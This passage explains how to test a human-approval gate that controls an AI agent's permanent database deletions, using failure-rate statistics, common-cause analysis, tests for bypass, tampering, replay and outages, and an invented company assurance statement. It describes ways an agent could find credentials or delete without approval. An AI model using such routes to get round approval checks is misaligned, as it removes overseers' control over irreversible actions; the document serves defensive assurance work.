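| 30 | Below 10% | 7 months |
| 300 | Below 1% | Almost 6 years |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 58 years |
| 3 million | Below one in a million | About 58,000 years |

If there is a single miss, the company needs about 470 tests in total, instead of 300, to support the same 1% limit. It may be tempted to explain the miss away or to relax the target afterwards. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, requires the company to set the acceptable rate before testing. If the upper limit from the tests is above that rate, the claim remains unresolved, even if nobody saw a failure.

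Real approvers will probably miss some harmful requests, and it takes only a few tests to expose a poor approver. Someone who catches 30% of harmful requests has about one chance in 170,000 of catching ten in a row. A year of weekly tests gives a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the engineer catches 26 of 52, her true rate is probably between 36% and 64%.

Software is much faster to test than people. At the 53 milliseconds per decision that Uchibeke measured, a gate could process 3 million test requests in less than two days. But the 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and 3 million variations on one deletion request don't satisfy that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. They cite data from some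 large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A long period without failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer knows nothing else about a system, a year without failure gives only an even chance of a second year without one. Repairs weaken the evidence further because they can introduce new faults. If the company changes the gate after a failed test, it should restart its failure-free count from zero.

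The result also needs precise wording, because "the gate passed 300 tests" could describe 300 successes selected from 310 attempts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on how to argue that a system is safe, recommends the claim "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures."

### When two safeguards fail together

Nuclear designers avoid millions of tests by combining safeguards. If two strong links each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. A third independent safeguard of the same quality would make that one in a billion. Showing a one-in-a-thousand failure rate by testing alone takes about 3,000 tests without a failure for each strong link, far fewer than the 3 million needed to show one in a million directly.

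The multiplication is valid only if nothing makes the safeguards fail together. Wolfgang gives the example of a fuel fire, which heats both strong links until neither can be relied on. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that stops working early in a fire. By the time the strong links might fail, the weapon can no longer detonate. A company could get a similar effect by ensuring that any fault that disables the gate also stops everyone from obtaining a deletion credential.

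Even a small shared cause has a large effect. Suppose each of two safeguards fails one time in a thousand, and 5% of those failures have a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005,

or about 5 in 100,000. This is some 50 times worse than one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so making either safeguard more resistant to its own separate faults would hardly help.

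THERP, an established method for estimating human error, adjusts the chance of a second error according to how closely it depends on the first. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes five levels, from zero to complete dependence. Five per cent corresponds roughly to the "low" level, so it is not a pessimistic assumption for people. THERP's original values were themselves assumptions, so a company should treat 5% as an illustration and look for its own shared causes, such as an administrator account, software library or database inventory that two safeguards both use.

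Without evidence that the safeguards fail independently, Srivastava allows only a much weaker claim. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a thousand might never fail together or might always do so, so the company can claim only that both will fail together at most one time in a thousand.

Two approvers can fail together even if they never speak to each other. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose half of the harmful requests describe the danger clearly and half have misleading descriptions. Each approver misses 10% of the clear requests and 90% of the misleading ones, or half of the harmful requests overall. Both approvers miss 41% of the harmful requests, rather than the 25% found by multiplying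 their overall miss rates, because their mistakes are concentrated on the misleading requests.

The company should therefore give both approvers the same seeded requests and count how many both miss, instead of multiplying their separate rates.

### Four tests, in order

The order of testing matters because some failures make later results irrelevant. For example, if the agent can delete a database without asking for approval, that database is unprotected even if the approver catches every harmful request.

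The tester should start by using the agent's own account to search for authorising secrets in every file, log, stored password and open browser session that the account can read. It helps to plant a dummy key first, because a search that misses the dummy could also miss a real one. The tester then tries to delete a test database without approval. Finally, the engineer replaces her signing key, as in the earlier test for stored knowledge. Regardless of its earlier record, the path fails if the search finds a usable secret, if the deletion succeeds, or if other software signs with the new key or stops working without it.

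The tester should next switch off the approval service while a deletion is waiting. Srivastava also recommends testing controls during partial outages, under heavy load and when something they depend on is working badly. For the gate, that could mean a slow network, a full disk or an unreachable key register. The test fails if the deletion goes ahead. It also fails, less obviously, if the gate refuses at first but then executes everything in its queue when the service returns, without checking for approvals. The tester should also stop the gate itself and confirm that the database still rejects the agent.

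If the gate refuses correctly during outages, the tester can tamper with a properly approved request. An unaltered request has to succeed first, since a gate that refused everything would pass every other part of this test. The tester then changes one field at a time, adds a second copy of a field, waits until the request has expired, and sends the same approval twice, including to two servers at once. The gate fails if it accepts an altered or expired request or allows a second deletion. Testers can easily overlook what happens after staff restore the gate from a backup. If the backup is an hour old, the gate may have no record of the approvals used since then, and any that haven't expired could work again.

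Seeded requests to the approvers come last, because they take the most time and the approvers' results depend on the rest of the path. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends a written plan that sets the sampling method, the number of tests and the acceptable error rate. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. Seeded requests should arrive during normal work and look like real ones. The gate needs a hidden list of them so that it blocks them even if someone approves them.

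An approver fails most clearly by approving more harmful requests than the plan allows, but refusing many legitimate requests is also a failure. The ICO recommends logging reviewers' reasons for overriding an AI system, and these can show when a reviewer stopped a harmful request by luck. For example, an engineer who refuses to delete "orders_old" because she never approves deletions on a Friday hasn't noticed the danger. Srivastava gives no credit for human oversight that a company hasn't measured with seeded errors at a realistic workload. For serious harms, the people who run the system may not be the only ones who measure it.

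After a change, the company needs to repeat only those of the four tests that the change affects. In Srivastava's method, each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. New wording on the approval screen would require new seeded requests, but not another search for secrets. Giving the agent a new tool would require the search, because the tool may be able to read files that the agent previously couldn't.

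### A model assurance statement

The company can then write a statement of what its approval path assures. Following Srivastava, the example below gives each claim its own result and omits an overall score, because strong cryptography could hide poor judgement in a combined score. Srivastava is an independent researcher and acknowledges that nobody has shown the method improves decisions, but separating the claims is useful even if the rest of the method proves too elaborate.

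The example also includes a backup claim, Strigini's (2025) term for a weaker claim that would still hold if the main one were wrong. The company and all its results are invented.

> **Dunmore Furniture: human approval of permanent database deletions**
>
> **Scope:** Deletions the cost-cutting agent requests through version 2.3 of the gate. This statement is dated 1 December 2026 and expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if Dunmore changes the agent's model or tools, the gate, the approval screen or the approvers.
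>
> **Claim 1 (supported): A person acted.**
>
> - **Evidence:** The gate accepts signatures only from registered security keys that require a touch and a PIN. An auditor searched everything the agent's account can read and found the planted dummy key, but no approver's key, unused approval or deletion credential. The account could not delete a test database or register a new security key.
> - **Limits:** If an approver has shared a PIN, the signature does not show who acted. The auditor may have missed a secret somewhere nobody thought to search. The emergency credential in the safe bypasses the gate, so this claim does not cover its use.
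>
> **Claim 2 (supported): The person approved this specific action.**
>
> - **Evidence:** The gate executed all 20 unaltered requests. It refused all 45 requests testers had altered, repeated or allowed to expire, and all 12 they sent during simulated outages. A reviewer from another department checked the code that verifies signatures.
> - **Limits:** The tests cover only the changes and outages the testers thought of, so Dunmore does not claim a failure rate. A request with a false description on the approver's screen would pass every check.
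>
> **Claim 3 (not supported): The person understood the action and meant to approve it.**
>
> - **Evidence:** Before testing, Dunmore set a target of refusing at least 90% of harmful requests. Over 12 weeks, the engineer refused 39 of 60 seeded requests (65%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 77%). A reviewer in Finance missed 15 of the same 60 requests, and both people missed 11. Independent mistakes would have produced about five shared misses.
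> - **Limits:** One request in 13 was a test, so both people were probably more alert than usual. None of the requests came from a skilled attacker.
> - **Consequence:** Dunmore does not treat a signature as evidence of judgement. Until a new test meets the target, the gate will refuse permanent deletions. The agent may only ask to move a database into storage from which staff can restore it for 30 days, and Finance will receive a weekly list of the databases there.
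>
> **Backup claim, if claim 1 or 2 is wrong:** Dunmore copies its production databases every night to an account that neither the agent nor the gate can use. Staff restored one of these copies in three hours on 20 November. If the latest copy is sound, Dunmore should lose no more than one day's records from a wrong deletion.
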